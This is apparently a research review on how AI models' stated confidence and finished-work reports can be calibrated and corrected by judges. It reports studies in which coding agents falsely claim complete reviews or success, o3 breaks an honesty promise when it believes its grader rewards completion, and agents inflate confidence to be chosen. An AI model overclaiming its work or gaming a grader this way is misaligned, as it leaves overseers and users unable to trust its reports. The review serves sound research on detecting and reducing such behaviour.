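The downstream model used the confidence figure most where it could not easily check the answer. In the search tasks, it searched more when the upstream model's stated confidence was low, and hiding the figure lowered scores by 6 to 9 points. In the review tasks, it could follow the reasoning itself, so hiding the figure did little harm. Random figures did more harm there, lowering maths accuracy by more than 5 points. A reader that has learned to trust stated confidence can therefore do worse with bad figures than with none.

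In MASCAL, the model writes an assessment of its answer, and the system then calculates a confidence figure from how strongly the model favours one of two designated symbols as its next output. When Fan and colleagues trained models to write the figure in their text instead, accuracy on the one-report search tasks was only 50.0%, and on logic problems the written figures separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. These results complicate the case for improving what models say. The better method, however, requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which outside users may not have.

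MASCAL shows what a developer can achieve with control over every model in the chain and a supply of questions with known answers. Its training also created no incentive for the upstream model to exaggerate, because the reward depended on whether the model's answer was correct and its confidence accurate, not on whether it persuaded the downstream model.

### How a source can respond to a discount

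A judge's correction can stop working when the source gains from a high score. Suppose a judge has found that A's claims of "95%" come true 70% of the time. It therefore divides A's stated odds by about 8, which turns 19 to 1 into 2.3 to 1. If A's training rewards high scores from this judge, a new version of A can gain by writing "99%" about the same repairs. The judge applies the old correction and reads the claim as 92%. Further checks will reveal the change and the judge will divide by more, but the next version can then gain by writing "99.9%".

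Economists have analysed where such a contest can settle. In the model of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, a sender knows the true value x of something and wants listeners to act as though it were higher by an amount b. An example is a financial analyst who wants investors to overvalue a stock. A share α of the listeners believe the message m literally. The others know the sender's strategy and work back to x, so the average response is (1 − α)x + αm. The sender wants that average to equal x + b, which it achieves with the message

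m = x + b/α

Suppose the true quality is 6 and the sender wants an average response of 7. If half the listeners are literal, the sender says 8, because the literal listeners act on 8 and the others act on the true 6. If only one listener in ten is literal, the sender has to say 16. The sender therefore inflates more when fewer listeners are literal, because each of them must be misled by more to raise the average to 7.

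This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The inflation persists even though the sophisticated listeners are right every time. It can also persist when it hurts the sender. With a single listener who may or may not be literal, the equilibrium message is the same, but the sender does worse the less likely the listener is to be literal. By the same reasoning, A could still have reason to inflate its claims even if a judge corrected them perfectly, as long as some other reader took them literally.

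The calculation assumes a scale with no upper limit, but confidence stops at 100%. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a scale with a top and finds that senders with the best news bunch together at the highest messages. For example, if a source adds 2 points to every rating on a scale that ends at 10, works of quality 8, 9 and 10 all get a 10. This is a more serious problem for a learning judge than the inflation itself, because a judge with a good record can undo a shift of 2 points but can't use the ratings to tell these three works apart.

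Kartik also explains that a sender can't easily escape inflation by telling the truth, because listeners who expect inflation would mark down an honest message too. A judge with a separate record for each source would eventually recognize that B was honest. But a new model has no record, and a judge that applied the average correction would underrate an honest one.

Both papers find that sources exaggerate less when lying is penalized. In one example, Kartik and colleagues add a penalty equal to k times the square of the exaggeration and assume that every listener is sophisticated. Exaggeration then never exceeds b/k, so doubling k halves the limit. This is the economic argument for changing the source's incentives. Checking A's claims and penalizing the false ones discourages exaggeration in this way, whereas correcting how the judge reads those claims does not.

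### Rising ratings in online markets

Ratings in online markets are an example of a scale losing its meaning. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large website where employers hire and rate remote workers. The share of workers who received a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Better work could explain a rise like this, so the researchers looked for other signs of satisfaction. The site had also asked employers for a private rating, which it showed to neither the worker nor future employers. These private ratings fell on average while public ratings of the same jobs rose. The researchers also trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments. The comments became warmer, but this explained at most half of the increase in stars. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars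 in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. In the journal version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) say more cautiously that "much of" the increase was inflation.

A policy change let Filippas and colleagues test what caused the inflation. After ten months, the site began to publish averages of the private ratings, in batches that usually kept workers from telling who had given which score. The private ratings started rising immediately, while the tone of the comments changed little. Since employers had little reason to fear retaliation, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers gave higher ratings to avoid harming the workers' prospects. They also explain that the inflation kept going because each low rating does more damage as low ratings become rarer, which makes employers even more reluctant to give them.

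These employers inflated their ratings of other people, like the kind speaker who praises a dull talk. A inflates its ratings of itself, so the mechanism doesn't carry over directly. The study does show that ratings can become less informative once they have consequences, and that they can bunch at the top of a scale, as they also do in Kartik's model, though for a different reason.

### Do models respond to the grader?

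A judge can cause inflation in this way only if models act on what earns a good score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's output. Telling a model what its grader rewards might make it suspect a test, so the researchers changed its beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another was taught the reverse.

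Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the model had learned about the grader made more difference after further training. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the change came mostly from the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

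The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little or no such trend.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues supports one premise of the inflation argument, that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader. However, they did not measure confidence or praise, and safety training might have changed the result. The experiment is also somewhat encouraging for developers who want to reward honest reports, because the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But such honesty may last only as long as the model holds that belief.

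*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their stated confidence when the payoff changes. Six agents each proposed a source of information for a web search, and a coordinator chose the two with the highest stated confidence. The researchers kept the proposals and the agents' initial confidence fixed, then asked the same models to report their confidence again under different payoff rules. When the models were told that being chosen was valuable, they reported confidence an average of 22 points higher than under a neutral request. Of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating, 96% exaggerated enough to gain one. Adding a Brier score to the payoff cut the average increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

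The Brier score guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy only when it is the whole reward. Suppose B honestly reports 80% and holds the last available place, while A believes its own proposal has a 75% chance of being useful. If A reports 81%, its expected Brier penalty rises by 0.06², or 0.0036, and it takes B's place. Exaggerating by an amount d benefits A whenever the place is worth more than d² times the weight on the Brier score. Since d can be tiny for an agent just below the cutoff, no fixed weight removes the incentive to exaggerate in every case.

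Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy that first deducts the value of being chosen, so that agents gain nothing from selection itself. The coordinator then checks a random sample of proposals, including some it didn't choose, and rewards chosen ones that turn out to be useful. It also charges each agent for what the others lose when that agent is chosen, and adds a Brier score. Under the paper's assumptions, honest reporting is then the single best policy.

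In the test of this method, a tool showed each agent the expected payoff of every report it could make. With the Brier score alone, 75% of agents crossed the cutoff, more than without the tool, perhaps because the tool made it obvious that exaggerating would raise their expected payoff. With the full method, fewer than 1% did. A simpler version, which only deducted the value of a place and added the Brier score, reduced this to 2% and reproduced the honest selection more often (92.5% against 85.5%). The full method was better when agents could estimate their payoffs only roughly.

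Both methods require the coordinator to know how much a place is worth to an agent. When its estimate was off by 5%, the full method reproduced the honest selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler one about 15%. The coordinator can check fewer proposals, but checking one in ten made the variance of the payments 15 to 30 times as high as checking all of them.

### When discounting is safe

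Discounting can't cause inflation through training if the model being judged isn't trained against the judge. If a company buys model A and uses a judge to check A's repairs, A stays the same however heavily the judge discounts the word "excellent". In the economists' model, this is close to the case where b is zero and the sender has no reason to inflate.

The company still has to be careful about what A knows. Zhou and colleagues' agents inflated their confidence just from reading the payoff rules, without further training. Scores can also influence A indirectly. If A's developer tries several new versions and releases the one the judge rates highest, that may be the version that exaggerates most.

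Even when a source trains against the judge, discounting its claims is better than believing them all. A judge that took "95%" and "99%" at face value would reward every exaggeration in full, with no later check to reverse the gain. In the economists' first model, speakers gain by exaggerating because of listeners who take them literally. A learning judge can reduce the reward further by checking a sample of each new version's work before its scores count. If the new version writes "99%" about every repair, the judge will then ignore the figure. The danger of inflation is also a reason to hide the words from the judge, since words it can't see earn no reward.

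A shared vocabulary fails if one model ignores it. Suppose B and most other models use "very likely" only above 90%, and the judge reads the term accordingly. If A uses it for every repair, the judge will trust A's claims because of how the other models use the term. The more consistently they follow the convention, the more reason the judge has to trust the term, and the more A gains.

Enforcing the vocabulary requires checking answers from every source, which is also the main work in learning each source's habits. Detecting a badly miscalibrated source takes fewer checks than correcting it precisely. If a source claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, 50 checked answers will usually reveal the gap, since chance alone would typically move the result by only about 4 points. The same number of checks would probably miss a source that is right 85% of the time. Once checks show that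 A is miscalibrated, its developer can retrain it. A company that bought A from someone else usually can't, so it has to correct A's claims, hide them from the judge or stop using the model.

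## How much models overstate, and how far they differ

Correcting for each model separately requires checked cases from each one. That work is worthwhile only if models differ in how much they overstate, so the spread between them matters as much as the average.

### Confidence in test answers

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to 11 models and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The table shows how much the gap between confidence and accuracy varied, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model was underconfident.

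| Question set | Lowest model | Median | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | −3 (o3) | +12 | +17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Rating prewritten answers | +2 (o3) | +12 | +44 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Law-school logic puzzles | −15 (o3) | +29 | +55 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Predicting age at death | −4 (Claude Sonnet 4) | +5 | +27 (Claude Haiku 3) |
| Reading comprehension | −22 (o3) | −14 | +2 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
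| Science questions | −15 (o3) | −5 | +3 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

On the trivia questions, nine of the 11 models were overconfident by 8 to 15 points, and a shared discount of 11 points would bring all nine within about 4 points of their actual accuracy. No shared discount works for the logic puzzles. Subtracting the median overconfidence of 29 points would leave o3 underconfident by 44 points and Llama 3.1 8B still overconfident by 26.

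Much of the spread on the logic puzzles comes from differences in ability. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 97%, while every model's stated confidence was at least 64%. The prewritten answers give a cleaner comparison because every model rated the same 1,790 answers, which the prompt presented as the model's own. About 52% of them were correct. A calibrated model's confidence would average 52% even if it couldn't tell which answers were wrong, because it would then give every answer 52%. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so models can use the scale very differently for identical answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the version before Sonnet 4, averaged 60%, so its record would have been a very poor guide to Sonnet 4's confidence.

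Overconfidence also rose with difficulty. In the lifespan questions, a model guessed when an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true chance. The models' confidence averaged 34% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%. A fixed discount to stated confidence would reduce the overconfidence on hard questions but worsen the underconfidence on easy ones.

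Models also differed in how much their overconfidence rose with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's rose by almost exactly one point for each point of added difficulty, which means its stated confidence barely moved. Claude Sonnet 3.7's overconfidence rose by 0.18 points. Some of the other models may have memorized the life tables, but these two showed almost no sign of it.

All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current models behave. The average gap can also be far larger than 9 points. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy. It also reports that with some prompt wordings, models often gave no readable confidence figure.

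### Predictions about software repairs

Coding agents overstated by a wider margin. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then read each finished repair and, without running the tests, estimated the chance that it worked. In a second version, the prompt told the copy to look for bugs before estimating.

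| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted, ordinary review | Predicted, search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted the most successes but had the fewest. In the ordinary review, the three models overstated their success by an average of 42 points. Subtracting 42 points from each model's prediction would reduce the errors to between 4 and 13 points, but Gemini would still look like the best model. Ranking the models correctly would require a separate correction for each.

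Correcting each model separately would do little to identify the failed repairs, though. For a random pair of one working and one faulty repair, GPT's ordinary review gave the working one the higher estimate 58% of the time, compared with 55% for Claude, 51% for Gemini and 50% for guessing.

Searching for bugs lowered every model's estimates that a repair would work. GPT's fell by about the same amount for working repairs (11 points) as for faulty ones (12 points), so the search just shifted the scale. A developer with checked cases could do better by rescaling the ordinary estimates, which cut the calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug search. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working repairs and 16 for faulty ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so the search seems to have added information for these models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line fix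 an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. With only 100 tasks, the differences for Claude and Gemini could still be due to chance, and the bug search cost about twice as much as an ordinary review.

Whether Claude overstated its chances also depended on when the researchers asked. Three quarters of the way through a task, it gave its work an average 17% chance of success, 10 points below its real success rate. After finishing, it gave an average of 61%. The earlier estimates were no better at predicting which tasks would succeed, because they were about as low for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed. A judge that had learned Claude's habits only from final reviews would lower the estimates in Claude's progress reports when it should raise them.

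A copy of the model that hadn't written the repair made these estimates, so they are more like a judge's assessment than an author's closing remark. Some of the overstatement may therefore come from the reviewer, a problem that also affects judges of other models' work.

### Reports of finished work

A closing report such as "review complete" contains no percentage, so researchers have to compare it with what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to do this, using five review tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files for each task were short enough for every model to take in at once, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the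 agent. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of missed files. It labelled a report an overclaim if the report falsely claimed a full review, an omission if the report didn't mention the missed files, and an admission if it did. The middle three columns of the table are shares of the incomplete runs only. The last column follows from the counts if we assume that agents that had opened every file did not report missing any.

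| Model | Missed a file | Overclaim | Omission | Admission | Review complete if no gap mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% | 23% |
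| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% | 48% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report "misleading" if it contains an overclaim or an omission. Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, with individual models ranging from 59% to 96%. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted or denied that its review was incomplete, while Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it had left out. A judge that distrusted the sentence "I reviewed every file" would catch Opus 5's misleading reports but miss most of Grok's.

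A judge that can see only the report needs the last column. The figures there vary widely, mainly because some models finish the job more often. A judge also learns more from some models' wording than from others'. When Opus 5 mentions no gap, the chance of a complete review rises from 39% to 52%. For GPT-5.6-luna, it rises only from 22% to 23%.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also tended to do worse reviews, missing 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But these rates may not be typical of ordinary work. The study used only five tasks, and results varied a good deal between them. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed them mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have counted against that model.

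In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents. They started from 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reports, and kept only cases where the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem or corrected itself. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. Others misreported a result, credited work to the wrong place or gave a faulty technical explanation.

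In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still pending. A judge that checked only the tests would have accepted the agent's claim.

The way Yang and colleagues chose their cases probably raised the 69.3%. Users have an obvious reason to challenge the word "fixed" when their program still crashes, but little reason to challenge a report that is too modest. The figure covers only errors that users caught, so it doesn't measure how common errors are. To measure that, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). Neither figure is broken down by model, so they don't help to decide between one shared correction and a separate correction for each model.

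Admissions of failure look much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With a sample this small, a true error rate of 13% would still produce no errors about one time in 20. But if the pattern holds, a judge could take admissions from every source nearly at face value and save its checked cases for claims of success.

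Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes similar behavior in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). His account is one practitioner's observation, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He writes that the models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, especially when the result is hard to check. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed.

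When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had actually done the conversion, the answer was no. He typically gets honest answers to direct questions like this, which suggests that a judge that can question the source should do so instead of relying on the closing report. He also finds AI reviewers useful, but they sometimes accept a misleading write-up even when he has told them which kind of cheating to look for.

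Greenblatt warns that his use is unusual because he gives agents large, difficult projects and leaves them to run for a long time. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5 but cheated much more, perhaps largely because he had begun to give it tasks that make cheating more likely. Some people have told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less.

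### Why models overstate

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. A grader that can't easily check the work has to rely heavily on the model's report. A model that admits it left three files unread may then score lower than one that claims a full review. Training often gives one score to the whole attempt, so a high score also reinforces the false claim at the end.

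Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. They also suggest how the same habit could arise even if graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did what they reported, the scores would never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would show only later, on longer tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

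Some evidence supports the grading explanation. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and it responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Højmark and colleagues also showed that o3 could act on what it expected its grader to reward. However, the GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI's change, and 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Either the change was too weak or it didn't carry over from impossible tasks to long and tedious ones.

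Michael and colleagues point out that overconfidence rises with difficulty whenever confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Confidence is then too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if nothing in training rewarded boasting. This simpler cause may account for the pattern in models, and it would explain why most of them were underconfident about reading comprehension, which a general habit of boasting would not. It doesn't explain why an agent claims to have read a file that its own record shows it never opened.

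Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause inside two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text alone and compared the model's internal activity with each answer. They focused on cases where the model became less confident when it saw the correct answer, because its high confidence in those cases plainly had nothing to do with being right.

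The comparison pointed to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raised the rating. The group was largely the same for all three sets of questions. Further substitutions showed that these components responded to the answer the model had committed to, mostly regardless of whether it was correct. When the researchers damped the ten most important components, the calibration error on one set of questions fell from 49 points to 11 for Qwen and from 57 to 2 for Llama. On multiple-choice exam questions, the error fell by only about a third for Qwen and just over half for Llama.

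These interventions are good evidence that the components cause the high ratings, at least in these two models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave similar results. They don't show where the components came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, may have strengthened them. They propose comparing models before and after those stages.

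Larger models' stated confidence may rest more on an assessment of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which used both ends of the confidence scale and had a calibration error of 12 points. They found that the model forms an assessment just after it finishes its answer, before it has to state its confidence. When they copied the internal state at that point from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The assessment also contained information that the probabilities of the answer's words did not. A model could still assess its answer properly while other components raise the figure it reports. A judge with a record of that model could correct for the increase, provided that the output still reflected some of the assessment.

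### When the figure is always at the maximum

If model A adds 15 points to every estimate, a judge given that figure can subtract 15 and recover the true chances. But if model C gives 99% for every answer, the judge can learn only how often C is right on average, not which of its answers are weaker, however many past cases are checked.

Many small models are close to this extreme. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to each of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and told them to state their confidence as a percentage. On average, they claimed at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers (72.4% to 96.8%, depending on the model), but their accuracy was only 59% to 76%. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. A judge would learn little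 from the confidence of any of the seven, so the differences between them hardly matter.

Cacioli used one simple prompt and always took the model's most likely output, so a better prompt might bring out more variation. Asking for one of ten verbal categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain", didn't help. It disrupted the answers, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

Large models can be overconfident too. Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to estimate its chance of success before it started each task. Its estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. It gave almost the same estimates for difficult tasks as for easy ones.

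A model may still have useful information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while a simple program that read the model's internal activity reached 0.84. To try to close the gap, Cacioli had the model answer each training question ten times, then retrained it to state the share of correct answers as its confidence.

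The first attempt failed because Cacioli had left out the questions that the model usually got wrong. Nearly every remaining example trained the model to say 95%, and its AUROC fell to 0.51. When Cacioli put those questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions. The retrained model almost always said either 5% or 95%. It was right 77% of the time when it said 95% and 22% of the time when it said 5%, so it was still badly calibrated, but a judge could now correct both figures. Retraining also lowered the model's accuracy on the trivia from 57% to 50%. Cacioli made the successful change after seeing the first result, so the experiment needs repeating.

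A developer can look for a saturated source before collecting any checked cases, because counting how often a model gives each figure doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Cacioli's screen rejects a source if more than 95% of its figures fall on the same side of 50%. That would correctly reject model C, but it would also reject an accurate model whose figures ran from 60% to 99% and were lower when it was wrong. A safer test is how widely the figures vary within the range the model uses. If nearly all of them are the same, the developer can skip the separate correction and either hide the figure from the judge or try another way of asking for it.

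## Whether a model's words keep their meaning across tasks

Once a source varies its wording, a judge can learn what the different words mean, but this knowledge stays accurate only as long as the source keeps using them the same way.

### How sure a model is when it writes "probably"

Liu and Cohan looked for changes in the meaning of 13 models' words, using 11 sets of questions on subjects from general knowledge to science. They told each model to answer briefly and use at most one epistemic marker per sentence. To estimate how sure a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question 20 more times. Another model compared each new answer with the sentence, scoring it 0 if the two were consistent, 1 if they conflicted and 0.5 if the comparison was unclear.

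internal confidence = 1 − (sum of the 20 scores) / 20

If 15 new answers agree with the sentence, two are unclear and three conflict with it, the scores add up to 4 and the internal confidence is 0.80. Liu and Cohan then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used a given marker on a given set of questions, and called the result the marker internal confidence. They averaged sentences with no hedge separately, and left out markers that a model had used fewer than ten times.

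Here are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B.

| Question set | "probably" | "likely" | "might" | "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| PopQA (often obscure people and works) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented answers) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

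"Possibly" on a science question goes with much higher confidence than "probably" on a hard factual one. The gaps between words also change from task to task. On HaluEval, a reader can learn a lot from whether the model wrote "probably" or "possibly". On SimpleQA, the four words go with similar levels of confidence, and the level for "might" is slightly higher than for "probably".

One of Liu and Cohan's measures of these shifts is the average distance between a marker's value, learned from one batch of questions, and the model's internal confidence in new sentences that contain the marker. Depending on the model, this error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 when the new questions came from the same set and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different set. It rose for every model. For example, a reader who learned the value of Qwen3-32B's "likely" from PopQA and applied it to SciQ would be off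 by about a third of the scale.

The spread measures how much a model's markers differ from each other within a task, and is the standard deviation of their values divided by the average. Rank agreement is a correlation that equals 1 if the markers fall in the same order on every set of questions and is near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Spread | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedges only |
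|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The order of the markers looks stable across tasks mostly because models tend to hedge when they are less sure. Rank agreement was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models when unhedged sentences counted as a marker, but when Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, agreement fell for 11 models, often steeply. A judge might therefore carry over the difference between hedged and plain sentences from one task to another, while treating "probably" and "possibly" alike. Even that would sometimes fail. On science questions, GPT-5's plain sentences had an average internal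 confidence of 0.74, below the 0.81 for its "most likely".

The models in this study gave short answers, mostly with reasoning mode off, and hedged because the prompt told them to. A coding agent that writes "probably fine" unprompted at the end of a long report may use such phrases more or less consistently than they did.

### Why a low error can mislead

Judged by error alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most consistent of the 13 models and Llama 3.1 8B the least, but Gemini's markers barely differ in value. If they average 0.90, a spread of 0.08 means a standard deviation of about 0.07. A reader who assumed 0.90 every time would then do nearly as well as one who had learned the value of each hedge. In the extreme case, a model that was always 90% sure but picked its hedges at random would have zero error within and across tasks, even though its hedges carried no information.

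The spread was narrow even though internal confidence ran from close to 0 to close to 1 within most sets of questions. The models' wording did not track it. Qwen3-32B once wrote that it was "uncertain" about a man's birthplace, although its 20 further answers all agreed with the one it gave. Its confidence when it used "uncertain" on those questions averaged 0.35. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake on a science question, using "often" in a sentence with an internal confidence of 0.25, when the average for that word was 0.89.

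Liu and Cohan also tried telling models in the prompt that they were highly aware of their own uncertainty. In earlier work, this prompt had brought models' use of hedges closer to how people read them. It narrowed the spread in all four models Liu and Cohan tested, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Hedges that sound more natural to a human reader may therefore give a judge less information about which answers the model doubts, which is a difficulty for people who want to change how models speak.

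### Being sure and being right

Internal confidence measures whether a model would give the same answer again. It is the right measure for checking whether the model reports its uncertainty faithfully. But a judge that has to accept or reject a repair usually needs to know whether the repair works, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this kind of mistake a self-consistent error and defines it as a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 further samples. Strong models make such errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports only a weak link between agreement and correctness, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On a set of very hard science questions, an advanced model was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

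Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the wrong answers of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. When the 32-billion-parameter model gave two wrong answers to the same problem in one maths set, they matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so agreement is no worse a guide overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, repeated sampling is less likely to reveal the error, and a marker could have high internal confidence partly because the model repeats its mistakes.

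A model's stated confidence may reflect more than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer questions and rate their confidence on a labeled ten-step scale. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or withdraw it. The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options predicted both about equally well. So when a model says it is "confident", the word may partly indicate that it will stand by its answer, which is of little use to a judge checking whether the answer is right.

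The direct solution is to define a marker's value as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured this for seven models and seven sets of questions. If a model wrote "fairly certain" in 100 answers and 85 were correct, the marker's value for that model and set was 85%. They then used the values from one batch of questions to predict accuracy on another.

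The average calibration error was 8.2 points when both batches came from the same set and 17.7 when they came from different sets. When the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 100 instead, the average error was 16.6 points. So even after a developer has checked thousands of answers on one subject, the corrected words are about as inaccurate on another subject as uncorrected numbers. The comparison within a task is less informative and doesn't show that words beat numbers, because only the words were corrected using checked cases.

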